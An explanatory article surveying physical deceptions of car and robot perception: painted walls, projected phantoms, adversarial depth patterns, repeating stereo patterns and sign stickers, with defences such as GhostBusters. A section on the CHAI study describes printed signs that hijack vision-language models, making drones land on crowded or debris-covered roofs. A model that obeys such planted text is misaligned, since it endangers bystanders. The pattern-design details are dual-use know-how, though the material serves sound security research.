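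In March 2025 Mark Rober, a science YouTuber and former NASA engineer, tested two cars with a wall painted to look like the road and sky around it. *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)* (George, 2025) reports that a Tesla Model Y, which relies on cameras, drove through the wall without braking. A Lexus with a lidar, a test vehicle from the lidar maker Luminar, stopped in front of it. Both cars had earlier stopped for a simulated child, so the Tesla could brake for an obstacle that wasn't disguised. The paint made little difference to the lidar because the wall still reflected its pulses.

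The Tesla was running Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system. Many critics thought Rober should have used the newer Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, which also requires a driver's supervision despite its name. Hawkins (2025), in *Mark Rober's Tesla video was more than a little weird*, replied that FSD uses the same cameras. That is a good answer about what the cameras can measure, but it doesn't settle how FSD would have behaved, since better software could make more use of the motion between frames.

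Some viewers doubted that Autopilot was on. Rober then released more footage, showing Autopilot on a few seconds before the crash and switching off a split second before impact. The late switch-off can't explain the crash. According to NDTV, Rober said he had set the speed to 40 mph. A car at that speed needs roughly 20 m to stop even with hard braking, so it should have started to brake more than a second earlier.

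Other objections concern how Rober ran the test. Autopilot came on at 39 mph in the video and at 42 mph in the extra footage, which suggests several takes, and the number of attempts is unknown. Luminar lent the Lexus and promoted the video on its website, though Rober said he received no payment. The cars also differed in software as well as sensors. Singh, in *New 'Wile E. Coyote' Wall Video*, could describe the software in the Lexus only as some sort of basic autonomy or safety software. If that software brakes for anything in the car's path, it may stop the car more readily than a system designed for everyday driving, regardless of the sensor.

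The crash damaged only the wall, so the OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists the test as a hazard rather than an incident.

### The repeat with two Teslas

About a week later another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with FSD switched on. According to PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025), his wall carried a printed photograph made to look like the road continuing. A truck supported the wall, so he could not let a car drive through it.

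Dnistran (2025), in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall*, gives the hardware and software of both cars. The first was a 2022 Model Y with Tesla's previous computer, Hardware 3, and FSD version 12.5.4.2. It did not detect the wall on any of several attempts, and Paul had to brake each time. Futurism quotes him as saying that the car registered the wall only when it was almost touching it.

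The other car was a Cybertruck with the newer Hardware 4 and FSD 13. It showed the wall on its screen early and stopped by itself on every run.

The repeat answers the objection that Rober had used the wrong software, because the older car failed with FSD as well. It also shows that a car without lidar can detect such a wall, but not why the Cybertruck did and the older car didn't. The Cybertruck had higher-resolution cameras and a newer computer, and its software processed the video at full resolution. It is also taller, so its cameras probably viewed the print from a different height, and a picture drawn in perspective is correct from only one position. According to MotorBiscuit, the Cybertruck's runs took place in the evening, and different light can make a print stand out from its surroundings or blend into them.

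Separating these causes would require changing one at a time and counting failures over many runs, which neither Rober nor Paul did. Their videos show that particular Teslas failed to detect a particular wall in spring 2025, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate or predict how later software would behave.

### Projected people and signs

The painted picture hid a real wall, but a picture can also create a phantom, an object that isn't there. Ben Nassi and colleagues had shown this five years earlier in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), a study of advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). They projected pictures of people and road signs or showed them on a screen, and two commercial systems, a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, treated them as real. Projectors and screens emit light, so these attacks were not strictly passive, but they exploit the same weakness as a printed picture.

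On a closed road, the team projected a pedestrian in front of a Model X with its cruise control set to 18 mph. The car detected the projection as a person and slowed to 14 mph. In another test, a stop sign appeared for half a second in the corner of a video advertisement, and a Model X on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. The team does not say how many times it ran either test, so these too are demonstrations.

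The researchers say object detectors mistake a projected pedestrian for a real one because they match features. The projection has the outline and colours of a real pedestrian, and the training images contained no projections labelled as false. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, also reported people in advertisements as pedestrians.

The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but neither could have detected a solid person there, because there was none. The team suspects that driving systems rely on the camera in such cases, and so react to phantoms, because ignoring a real pedestrian could be fatal.

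### GhostBusters

To detect phantoms without another sensor, the team built GhostBusters, which checks road signs after a detector has found them. Four small neural networks each examine one property:

- **Light:** how bright the sign is. A projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one.
- **Context:** the surroundings, with the sign itself masked out. A sign belongs on a post and not in the sky.
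- **Surface:** the texture of the sign. A projection onto a wall or a tree also shows bricks or leaves.
- **Depth:** how the sign and its surroundings move between frames, which gives a rough idea of their shape and position.

Another network combines the four results and classifies the sign as real or false. Depth alone would not be enough, because a real road sign is as flat as a picture of one.

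The team trained the system on dashcam images of real signs at night and of signs projected onto nine surfaces, then tested it on 5,108 other images. It detected 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real sign. A single network trained for the same task detected 97.6% of them. The check took about 1.2 ms per sign, so it could run while a car is driving.

The team also tested the phantoms against seven sign detectors. On average, the phantoms deceived the detectors about 90% of the time without GhostBusters and less than 1% of the time with it. The team reports a rate of 0.01% with GhostBusters, but even one image out of 5,108 is 0.02%, so "less than 1%" is the safer figure.

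These are strong results for the kind of phantom in the training data. But the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the detector would work on new streets or with new projectors. A printed sign would be harder to recognise as fake than a projected one, because it gives off no extra light and the bricks behind it don't show through.

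The team also tested eight digital attacks in which the attacker knew the networks. On average, the combined system was more than 50% more accurate than the individual networks, because an attacker who fools one network still has to fool the others.

GhostBusters checks only what a detector has already reported. It can discard a false stop sign, but it could not have helped the Tesla in front of the painted wall, because the car's system reported nothing to check.

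### Patterns that change the estimated distance

The painted wall exploits cues that also work on people. A printed pattern can instead exploit peculiarities of one neural network, so it doesn't have to resemble anything. In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zheng, Lin and colleagues used a method called 3D2Fool to cover cars with a pattern that made depth networks place them too far away. Earlier attacks had used a flat patch on one part of the car, which lost much of its effect when the camera moved, whereas a pattern over the whole body is visible from every side.

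The team first tested four depth networks in the CARLA simulator. The errors are averages over all the pixels that belong to the car:

| Network | Ordinary car | Random colours | 3D2Fool pattern | Pixels wrong by more than 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 1.25 m | 3.07 m | 12.75 m | 49.6% |
| Depthhints | 1.12 m | 2.83 m | 10.31 m | 41.3% |
| Manydepth | 0.82 m | 1.09 m | 6.78 m | 25% |
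| Robustdepth | 0.13 m | 0.24 m | 2.24 m | 3.2% |

An unusual paint job causes some of the error, as the test with random colours shows, but far less than the optimised pattern does. Zheng and colleagues say that the car vanishes from the depth map, and in their pictures it nearly does, but even with Monodepth2 only about half of its pixels were wrong by more than 10 m. A planner that brakes for any near surface might still react to the rest.

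Robustdepth was by far the hardest to deceive. Its developers had trained it on images with simulated bad weather, which probably taught it to rely less on fine patterns of colour. Manydepth can use several frames of a video, but its smaller error in this test isn't evidence that motion helps, because the team took the test images from random camera positions and not from continuous drives.

The physical test used 1:24 model cars and 300 phone photographs. Monodepth2's average error was 10.21 m outdoors and 10.67 m indoors. An error of over 10 m for a toy car in a room makes sense only if the network processed the toy as a full-size car some distance away, which is another example of the ambiguity between size and distance. The test shows that the pattern still works when printed and photographed in real light, but not how it would work on a full-size car on a road. It also used only Monodepth2,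 the network most affected by the pattern in simulation.

Some evidence comes from full-size cars. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) cites an earlier study in which printed patches on a vehicle caused average errors above 6 m in real driving video. It also describes Pi-Jack, a patch that imitates perspective cues, combining the printed pattern with the idea behind the painted wall. The paper's own attack, SLASH, uses ordinary-looking damage to the camera lens. This affects one car wherever it drives, but the attacker needs access to the camera, which a pattern placed in the scene does not require.

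Other recent work has returned to projectors. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) projected patterns of light onto an object and chose among them using images from the real camera instead of a simulation. Parts of the object disappeared from the estimated scene. Patterns designed in simulation usually become less effective with real lenses and lighting. Testing in the real setting avoids this problem, but the attacker needs a similar camera and time to experiment.

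### Signs that give orders

Some newer robots pass their camera images to a vision-language model, a neural network that takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Such a model can cope with unusual situations, partly because it can read. But it may also treat words in the scene as instructions. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this with printed signs. (CHAI stands for command hijacking against embodied AI.)

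UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for a drone's emergency landing. Each trial consisted of one simulated image and one answer, with no flight. When the researchers added a sign to the crowded roof to make it seem the right place to land, the model chose that roof in 68.1% of trials. A revised version of the study gives 72.75%.

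The revised study compares two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5, whose weights are public. The figures are the share of images for which the model gave the answer that the attacker wanted:

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, images used to design the sign | 0% | 72.75% | 15.50% | 66.43% |
| Landing, new images | 0% | 71.38% | 21.88% | 52.22% |
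| Small robot car, sign on another vehicle | 4.28% | 87.76% | 17.40% | 54.29% |
| Small robot car, separate sign | 4.28% | 92.50% | 17.40% | 42.14% |

A real robot car drove through a university corridor past signs printed on paper. InternVL made more mistakes than GPT-4o when there was no sign, so the sign's effect on it is smaller than it appears in the last column. The researchers think GPT-4o was easier to misdirect because it is better at reading text.

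GPT-4o also directed complete simulated flights, choosing between a clear roof and one covered in debris. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs with the sign.

This differs from a wrong depth estimate because the model can perceive the scene correctly and still choose badly. In the corridor, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the other vehicle and the risk of a collision, then gave the sign as a reason to drive on. In a landing test, it described the safe roof as apparently empty but chose the other because a sign labeled it safe. Better distance measurements would not correct such decisions, because a lidar would report the same obstacles that the model had already mentioned.

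A meaningless printed pattern had much less effect in the same landing task. It succeeded in 10% of cases when it covered 5.5% of the image, and in 40% when it covered 64%. The team tested these patterns on a different model, LLaVA, so the comparison is only rough.

Not every sign worked. In two driving scenes with pedestrians on the crossing, GPT-4o gave the correct command to stop despite a sign with the instruction to go on. Changing only the colours of one of these signs made the attack succeed, and the researchers can't fully explain why appearance matters. They also assume that the attacker knows the robot's written instructions and can test signs on the same model beforehand. Both models are old, and the results don't show how newer ones would respond.

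Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also misdirected the model, so a robot may follow a sign that bystanders do not understand.

A robot could accept instructions only from authorised people. Burbano and colleagues point out that this might work in a household but not on a public street, where a robot can't know in advance who will need to direct it. Ignoring all text would be simpler, but then a car could not follow a construction worker's handwritten detour sign. They argue that the robot has to judge whether an instruction suits its surroundings and its task. For the drone, this would mean giving more weight to the people it can see on the roof than to any sign.

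## Why do repeating patterns give stereo cameras the wrong distance?

A single image can't show whether an object is small and close or large and far away. A stereo camera resolves this by measuring how far each spot shifts between two images, so it could have placed Mark Rober's painted wall at its true distance. The software must first find the same spot in both images. On a fence or a striped board, many spots look alike, and if the software pairs the wrong ones, it measures the wrong shift and calculates the wrong distance.

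### From a shift to a distance

The two lenses of a stereo camera point in the same direction and sit side by side at a distance B, the baseline. A spot at the sideways position X and the distance Z appears at fX/Z in the left image, where f is the focal length in pixels. The right lens sits B further to the right, so the same spot appears at f(X − B)/Z in its image. The difference between the two positions is the disparity, d = fB/Z, and therefore

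Z = fB / d

For a stereo camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and a baseline of 0.12 m, fB is 84, so a disparity of 12 pixels means a distance of 7 m. Matching errors are more serious for distant objects because their disparity is smaller. At 7 m, a disparity one pixel too small gives 7.6 m. At 42 m, where the true disparity is only two pixels, the same error gives 84 m.

To find the disparity, the software first uses calibration data to align the two images so that each point in the scene appears on the same row in both. Then it takes a small block of pixels from the left image, slides it along the same row of the right image, and calculates a matching cost for each shift, such as the average difference in brightness. It uses the shift with the lowest cost as the disparity.

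On an irregular surface such as bark, the cost usually has one clear minimum. Suppose instead that the surface 7 m away has vertical stripes that repeat every four pixels, two black ones with a brightness of 0 and two white ones with a brightness of 100:

| Disparity tested | Matching cost | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 10.5 m |
| 9 | 50 | 9.3 m |
| 10 | 100 | 8.4 m |
| 11 | 50 | 7.6 m |
| 12 (true) | 0 | 7.0 m |
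| 13 | 50 | 6.5 m |
| 14 | 100 | 6.0 m |
| 15 | 50 | 5.6 m |
| 16 | 0 | 5.25 m |

Three disparities fit perfectly, and nothing in the block shows which one is right. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, write this periodic ambiguity as

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

where C(x, d) is the cost of disparity d at pixel x, s is the number of pixels after which the pattern repeats, and n is any whole number.

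Driving closer does not remove the ambiguity. At 3.5 m, the true disparity is 24 pixels and the stripes repeat every eight pixels, so the next match farther away is at 16 pixels, or 5.25 m, which is still one and a half times the true distance. A robot that keeps making the same wrong match therefore detects a steady, plausible surface, except that it approaches at one and a half times the robot's speed.

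### What decides between equal matches

In real images the matching costs are never exactly equal, so small differences between them determine which match the camera picks. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue et al., 2026) traces the weakness to the way stereo cameras divide the scene into pixels and to their calibration.

Stereo software that tests only whole-pixel disparities can match the wrong repeat of a pattern. In an invented example, the true disparity is 12.4 pixels, which corresponds to 6.8 m, and the pattern repeats every 3.6 pixels. The closest disparity the software tests, 12, is off by 0.4 pixels and matches imperfectly, while 16 is exactly one repeat away from the true value and matches perfectly, so the software reports 5.25 m. Many programs refine the disparity to a fraction of a pixel, but only after choosing a whole number. Calibration errors could have a similar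 effect because they shift one image slightly against the other.

A common safeguard discards a match if the second-best one is nearly as good. That works for the striped surface in the table, but it may fail here, because the wrong match is clearly better than the right one.

Neighbouring pixels can help a stereo algorithm choose the right match. Block matching (BM), the simplest classical method, treats each block separately, while semi-global block matching (SGBM) adds a penalty wherever neighbouring pixels receive different disparities. If a small striped patch hangs on a brick wall, the bricks around it are easier to match, and a wrong disparity for the patch would create a jump at its border. The penalty helps less with a whole fence panel, because assigning the entire panel a false distance adds no jumps inside it, and its edges already have a jump to the background.

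### Why neural networks inherit the weakness

Most modern stereo software uses neural networks, but these still compare the two images. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, describe the usual four stages:

1. The network turns each image into features, numbers that describe each pixel and its surroundings.
2. It calculates a matching cost for every pixel at every possible disparity.
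3. It uses neighbouring costs to suppress noise.
4. It converts the costs into probabilities and averages the disparities, each weighted by its probability.

Features cover a larger area than a small block of pixels, so a network can sometimes use a nearby gate or a broken slat to identify a particular fence post. In the middle of a long uniform fence, the surroundings also repeat, so the features do too.

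Averaging can add its own error. If the network assigns a probability of one half to each of two disparities, 12 and 16 pixels, the average is 14 pixels, which corresponds to a distance of 6 m. No candidate surface lies at that distance, and 14 pixels is the worst possible match in the table above. Some networks, such as RAFT-Stereo, refine their estimate in repeated steps instead of taking a single average, but they also start by comparing features.

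### The Florida study

Bhupathiraju and colleagues from the University of Florida and two Japanese universities published the broadest test of this weakness in September 2026, ahead of the ACM CCS security conference in November. They tested the matching algorithms BM and SGBM, three neural networks (PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch), a model that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. The attack used simple repeating patterns and no machine learning.

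In the largest shifts with the ZED2, the patterns made obstacles appear 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. An object must be more than 12 m away to appear 12 m closer, so the camera does not have to be right in front of the pattern for the error to occur.

According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the researchers also tested the attack on a driving system by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The perception system measured part of the car as closer than it was, and half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. In the CARLA simulator, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

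This is good evidence that a wrong disparity can pass through the later stages of driving software and affect braking. Making obstacles appear too far away is the more dangerous error, but a shift measured with a camera doesn't show how a vehicle would drive in that case.

This version, like the projected pedestrians, is not strictly passive. A printed or painted pattern could cause the same matching error, though its contrast would vary with daylight.

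DoubleStar, an earlier attack presented by Zhou, Yan and colleagues in 2022, shines plain light at a stereo camera from a distance. The light causes lens flare in both images, and stereo matching turns the flare into a false obstacle. DoubleStar needs a lamp aimed at the camera, whereas a pattern only has to be in view.

### Small patches are harder

Many early attacks on stereo networks altered the left and right images separately, which no real object can do because both cameras view the same surface. Others spread a repeating pattern over the entire image, which is just as impractical. Xing and colleagues therefore tested a repeating pattern that covers only a patch within the scene.

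Simple repeating patterns barely changed the distance estimated by the neural network RAFT-Stereo. When researchers inserted patches with these patterns into KITTI road images, the network estimated 7.1 m for a patch at a true distance of 7 m. The researchers conclude that repetition alone does not create enough ambiguity in a small area. The surroundings probably help the network too, as the bricks around a striped patch do in the classical case.

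With regular gaps between the repeated elements, one arrangement still gave an estimate of only 7.2 m, but another gave 12.7 m and a third gave 14.1 m, about twice the true distance. The errors were larger for patches further away, and the most effective arrangement gave an estimate of more than 40 m at a true distance of 23 m. The patches still had little effect close to the camera, and their effect varied with the spacing and the viewing angle.

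The team then used a computer to optimise the elements and the gaps together. They aimed for a disparity of zero, which the depth formula converts to an infinite distance, so that the patch would disappear into the background. In a side-by-side comparison, the new patch fooled both RAFT-Stereo and an Intel RealSense camera, while an older repeating patch fooled neither, so the effect can survive printing and real light.

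This finding can be reconciled with the Florida study, in which simple patterns were enough, because that study did not test RAFT-Stereo and a pattern that exploits a camera's pixel grid differs from an arbitrary repeating one. Together, the two studies suggest that repetition creates the ambiguity and that other details determine whether the software resolves it wrongly. A robot that passes a striped sign will often measure its distance correctly.

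### Patterns that work on several networks

An attacker usually doesn't know which stereo network a vehicle uses. Liu and colleagues first tested patches optimised pixel by pixel for one network on other networks. They used nine networks, which gives 72 pairings of a source and a different target. The patches transferred poorly in 61 to 72 of these pairings, depending on which of the four stages they had been optimised to disrupt.

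The team's own attack, PatchHunter, searches about 44,000 combinations of basic visual properties, such as brightness, colour and texture, for ones that produce large errors, rather than optimising individual pixels. It needs no knowledge of the network's inner workings. In one version the attacker can test patterns on the target network, and in the other only on a different network. On KITTI images not used in the search, the patterns worked as well as or better than the best pixel-by-pixel patches, even though the designers of those patches had full access to the network.

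The patterns that the search found for different networks shared several features, including repeated blocks. Changing any of these features made the attack noticeably less effective. This supports the idea that the weakness comes from stereo matching in general and not from one network's training. It also fits Xing and colleagues' result, since repetition helped but was not sufficient.

The main measure was D1-all, the share of pixels whose disparity is off by more than three pixels and by more than 5% of the true value. For the example camera and a patch at 7 m, a pixel counts as wrong if its estimated distance is more than 9.3 m or less than 5.6 m. The tests began in CARLA, with different weather, lighting and camera baselines, and then used a small unmanned vehicle with industrial stereo cameras. Even in low light, PatchHunter's patterns could make more than 40% of the patch's pixels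 wrong, while the older kind of patch had almost no effect.

### A texture over the whole car

A flat patch covers only part of a car, so the car's outline can remain visible in the depth map. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025) instead optimised a texture for the entire body. Their "merging attack" is meant to make each part of the car appear as far away as the background next to it. A second version makes the car appear much too close, which could cause sudden braking.

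The two cameras see a curved car body from slightly different angles. Earlier studies had shifted a flat patch between the images, but such patches lost most of their effect on a three-dimensional car. The 3D2Fool texture, optimised for single-camera networks, also lost most of its effect. A pattern that exploits perspective cues does not necessarily create a false match between two images.

The merging texture worked on all five networks in the comparison. On a score for how much the car still differed from its background, an ordinary car got 0.57 to 0.79 and the textured car got 0.06 to 0.08. Random colours had almost no effect on this score. Another score, for the effect on a complete driving system, was 0.62 to 0.76 for the texture, at most 0.17 for two earlier patches, and zero for an ordinary or randomly coloured car. Zhao and colleagues report that the failures included missed obstacles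 and faulty path planning.

This attack has the same target as the striped patterns but may not work the same way. The optimisation could use anything that made the networks fail, and periodic ambiguity may have contributed little. A defence that looks for repetition could therefore miss it.

These results can't be ranked against each other. A D1-all of 0.4 gives the share of wrong pixels but not whether the patch appeared nearer or farther. Xing and colleagues' averages in metres do give the direction, but a planner may react to a few correct pixels that can't be seen in an average. The Florida figures for the ZED2 are maximum shifts. The braking test and Zhao and colleagues' system score are closer to what matters on the road, but one involves a car that appears too close and the other mainly a car that disappears.

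### Fences, tiles and façades

Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida research, points out that stripes on a fence or other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. She therefore considers it a safety problem as well as a security problem.

When the lenses sit side by side, a pattern causes this error only if it repeats horizontally, as railings, corrugated shutters and tiled walls do. Horizontal slats, such as those of a blind, cause a different problem. A block from the middle of a slat looks the same at every sideways shift, so no shift gives a clearly best match.

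Large patterns can produce large errors. Suppose an office façade 50 m away has windows 3 m apart. For the example camera, the true disparity is about 1.7 pixels and the windows repeat every 42 pixels, so the next match is at 43.7 pixels, which would put the façade 1.9 m in front of the robot. A drainpipe, a door or an open window usually breaks the repetition, but a small matching block may not contain one.

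An accidental pattern is less likely than a deliberate one to have the worst possible spacing for a given camera. But a delivery robot may pass thousands of fences a year, at many distances and angles, so developers could collect good test cases from ordinary drives without designing an attack.

### Defences inside stereo matching

One possible defence is to train the network on images that contain such patterns. PatchHunter's results offer some hope for this, because a network might learn to resist many patterns with shared features at once. But the search needs only the network's output, so an attacker could repeat it against the retrained version. In Zhu and colleagues' attack on lidar, a more extensive search partly overcame retraining.

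Training also can't supply information that the images lack. If a uniform pattern fills the whole view, a network's distance estimate is only a guess, though the network can be trained to flag it as uncertain. Rampazzi argues for correcting the underlying weakness instead of adding more training examples.

Her team found existing defences ineffective and developed two of its own. For classical methods, the team changed the software so that it recognises repeated patterns and does not select a wrong depth. For neural networks, it modified the models to respond differently to such patterns. The strategy relies on similarity scores, which measure how well parts of the two images match. In the table for the striped surface, the lowest cost alone looks like a perfect match, but the full row of costs points to a repeated pattern because it has several equally spaced minima, which an irregular surface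 rarely produces.

Software can detect an ambiguous match more easily than it can resolve one. If it discards every doubtful match, the depth map has a hole where the fence is. As with missing lidar returns, the robot may drive into an obstacle if the planner treats the hole as free space, but will stop at every railing if the planner treats it as blocked.

A third camera can recover some of the missing information. Suppose it forms a second pair with a baseline of 0.17 m. The striped surface at 7 m then has a disparity of 17 pixels, and the stripes still repeat every four, so the neighbouring matches are 13 and 21:

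| Baseline | Possible distances |
|---|---|
| 0.12 m | 10.5 m, 7.0 m, 5.25 m |
| 0.17 m | 9.2 m, 7.0 m, 5.7 m |

Only 7 m appears in both rows. Further along the two lists, some false distances nearly coincide, such as 4.2 m and 4.1 m, so a little noise could still cause a wrong match. A lidar does not have this problem, because it measures distance by timing its own pulses and does not need to match stripes between two images.

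## Do the attacks work on commercial cars and small robots?

Researchers have tested most of these attacks on research vehicles, on recorded data or on a detector running by itself. The published success rates don't carry over directly to production cars, which have more software that processes the detector's output, or to warehouse carts, which may have no such detector.

### From a deceived detector to a crash

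A tracker usually sits between the detector and the planner and links detections from successive frames. It typically waits for several detections before it reports a new object, so it may never report a phantom that flickers. It also keeps an object after the detector loses it, for no more than about three seconds according to Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. If the detector misses an obstacle for half a second, the tracker therefore continues to report it.

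The planner must then determine that the object is in the vehicle's path, and the brakes may have their own threshold. The emergency brakes never engaged in Sato and colleagues' tests with a Toyota Camry.

Higher speed makes phantom obstacles less effective as an attack, but makes hiding real obstacles more effective. Yahia and colleagues used a mirror to make a car travelling at 8 km/h brake. At that speed, a lidar that turns ten times a second scans a phantom about 45 times while the car covers 10 m. At 50 km/h it completes seven scans over the same distance, so the tracker is less likely to register the phantom as a real object.

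A hidden obstacle becomes more dangerous with speed because the braking distance grows with its square:

s = v² / (2a)

Braking hard at 7 m/s², a car needs about 0.35 m to stop from 8 km/h and 14 m from 50 km/h, not counting reaction time. If a hidden obstacle reappears 5 m ahead, the slower car stops easily but the faster one hits it. Tests at 8 km/h therefore probably overstate the danger of phantoms and understate the danger of hidden obstacles.

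### Stickers on signs and four production cars

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks on traffic-sign recognition work on commercial cars. They used four models from 2023 and 2024, a stop sign and a 25 mph sign, and three kinds of sticker meant to make a sign undetectable. They designed each sticker using two public detectors because the cars' software is secret. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers. On public detectors, the rebuilt versions worked about as well as the originals or better.

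Not every car recognises both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, sticker and public detector. The team tested each one three times, driving at 5 mph on a sunny car-park roof. The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two. The attacks therefore succeeded in 6.67% of tests, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported against detectors other than the one used to design the stickers.

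The published rates also did not predict which stickers would work. One of the two successes came from a method with a published rate of 18.9%, while the method with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. Both successes were stop-sign attacks on the same car, which still recognised the speed-limit sign.

Many of the failures probably occurred because some cars keep detected signs in memory. The team showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there.

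With such a memory, a sticker has to hide the sign at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a fake sign has to succeed only once. If the car has n independent chances and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, the two overall success rates are

P(hide) = pⁿ and P(fake) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten independent chances, a sticker that works 90% of the time hides the sign in only 35% of drives, but a fake sign that works 10% of the time appears in 65%. Real frames are not independent, because a sticker that fails at 15 m tends to fail there on every drive. When Wang and colleagues took the memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from a published range of roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

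Memory cannot explain every failed attack, however. The one car without it also recognised the stop sign in every run, and the car that missed the stop sign has it. The cars' detectors probably also differ from the public ones in ways that affect whether the stickers work.

The team estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This is generous, because it counts all sales of five brands, and the team tested only one model from each of four. The low overall success rate also doesn't apply to every kind of attack, since Tsuruoka and colleagues' retroreflective patches worked on two production cars in most runs.

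### Obstacles instead of signs

Because signs don't move, a car's software can safely keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. If the software kept pedestrians in memory as long, the car would brake for people who had already left the road. Obstacle detection therefore probably uses a shorter memory, which would make an obstacle easier to hide than a sign.

The evidence on obstacle detection in production cars is more limited. The tests with painted walls and a projected pedestrian used only a few Teslas and did not measure a failure rate.

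Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe AdvRoad, a printed poster that blends into the road surface and makes camera-based detectors report an object on it. The attack worked on several detectors and in physical tests. Given the traffic-sign results, this success may not predict how often a production car would brake.

### What changes on a small robot

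Many warehouse, delivery and cleaning robots have a lidar that scans a single horizontal plane near the floor. They have few other sensors, move slowly and cover the same rooms every day. The effects of each deception on these robots are mostly inferred from the geometry.

A reflective sheet on the floor should have no effect on such a lidar, because the beams never reach the floor. The sheet might still deceive a downward-facing sensor that detects stairs. The robot would treat a missing return as a drop and stop or turn away.

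Upright mirrors should work better on robots with single-plane lidar than on cars, because a mirror has to cover an obstacle only at the height of the scan. Mirrors and glass doors that reach the floor are also common indoors. According to *3DRef* (2024), a dataset for detecting reflections, they often create phantom walls in the occupancy grids of such robots, which then avoid open space. A filter like MirrorGuard would have trouble on these robots because it looks for flat, upright surfaces, and a single-plane scan reduces every surface to a line.

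Retroreflectors at scan height are a known problem in industry, so safety scanners need extra allowances. Printed pictures cannot deceive a robot that has only a lidar. They may work better on a robot with a camera than on a car, because an attacker who knows the camera's height can match the picture's perspective to it. Repeating patterns are a risk for robots with stereo cameras such as the Intel RealSense, which researchers have deceived in tests.

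Low speed makes most errors less harmful. A cart that moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² stops within half a metre. A phantom obstacle is therefore more likely to block a corridor than to cause a crash, though a blocked corridor matters if the robot is carrying medicine. However, a slow approach gives false points more time to build up in the occupancy grid.

Familiar surroundings could help either the robot or the attacker. A robot can detect a new wall by comparing its surroundings with a stored map, but people move pallets and furniture all the time, so it has to accept most changes. An attacker who knows the route can set up one mirror that affects every trip.

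Legged robots are an exception to the rule that small errors do little harm. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, a 2026 survey, points out that on stairs these robots need centimetre accuracy to place their feet and keep their balance. The survey makes this point about lidar attacks in general, but a bright retroreflector can cause errors of a few centimetres, which would hardly matter to a car but might make a legged robot stumble.

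### What researchers have tested on small robots

*On the Cyber-Physical Security of Commercial Indoor Delivery Robot Systems*, by Alshammari, Luo and Chen, surveys 40 robot models from 14 companies, using data sheets, manuals and videos. All 40 avoid obstacles and have an emergency button, and five use markers on the ceiling. The team lists sensors, cameras and navigation among the points where a physical attack could begin.

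The survey's experiments covered only the Android app of one robot. The researchers could change the app's interface and found a backup setting that might expose maps of the building. They did not try to deceive a sensor, so the survey shows where a deception might start but gives no success rate. They planned to examine a complete robot later.

In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) tested printed patterns against a camera-guided robot in a simulator. The robot had to find an object, such as a television or a plant, in an unfamiliar home. They attached a partly transparent patch to the object, optimised with full knowledge of the robot's detector. The robot's success rate fell from 94.85% to 72.46% on average.

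Navigation can partly make up for a failing detector, as the television results show. In a separate test from many viewpoints, the detector missed the television in 98% of views with the patch, up from 19% without it. The robot still reached the television in 60% of runs with the patch, down from 100% without it, presumably because one good view was enough. The patch did not change the success rate for the bed.

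The rates for single objects are rough. The study mentions 100 runs, but the 93.75% it reports for the plant can't come from 100 runs. The percentages would fit 100 runs spread over all six objects. The patches hid the robot's goal rather than an obstacle in its way, so they would usually cause a longer search, not a collision.

Solanki, Beirne and colleagues (2025), in *ReAL*, developed a detector for reflections in lidar scans, based on a support vector machine. This type of classifier learns a boundary between two groups of labelled examples, here normal and reflected measurements, and places it as far as possible from both. Bouferroum and colleagues note that the tests took place in a laboratory, at short range, with a lidar that scans a single line.

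That is the kind of lidar many small robots use, so ReAL is more relevant to them than most research on cars. A robot could slow down when ReAL raises an alarm, but ReAL doesn't identify which returns are reflections, so the robot couldn't use it to remove those points from its map.

### When a robot mistakes its own position

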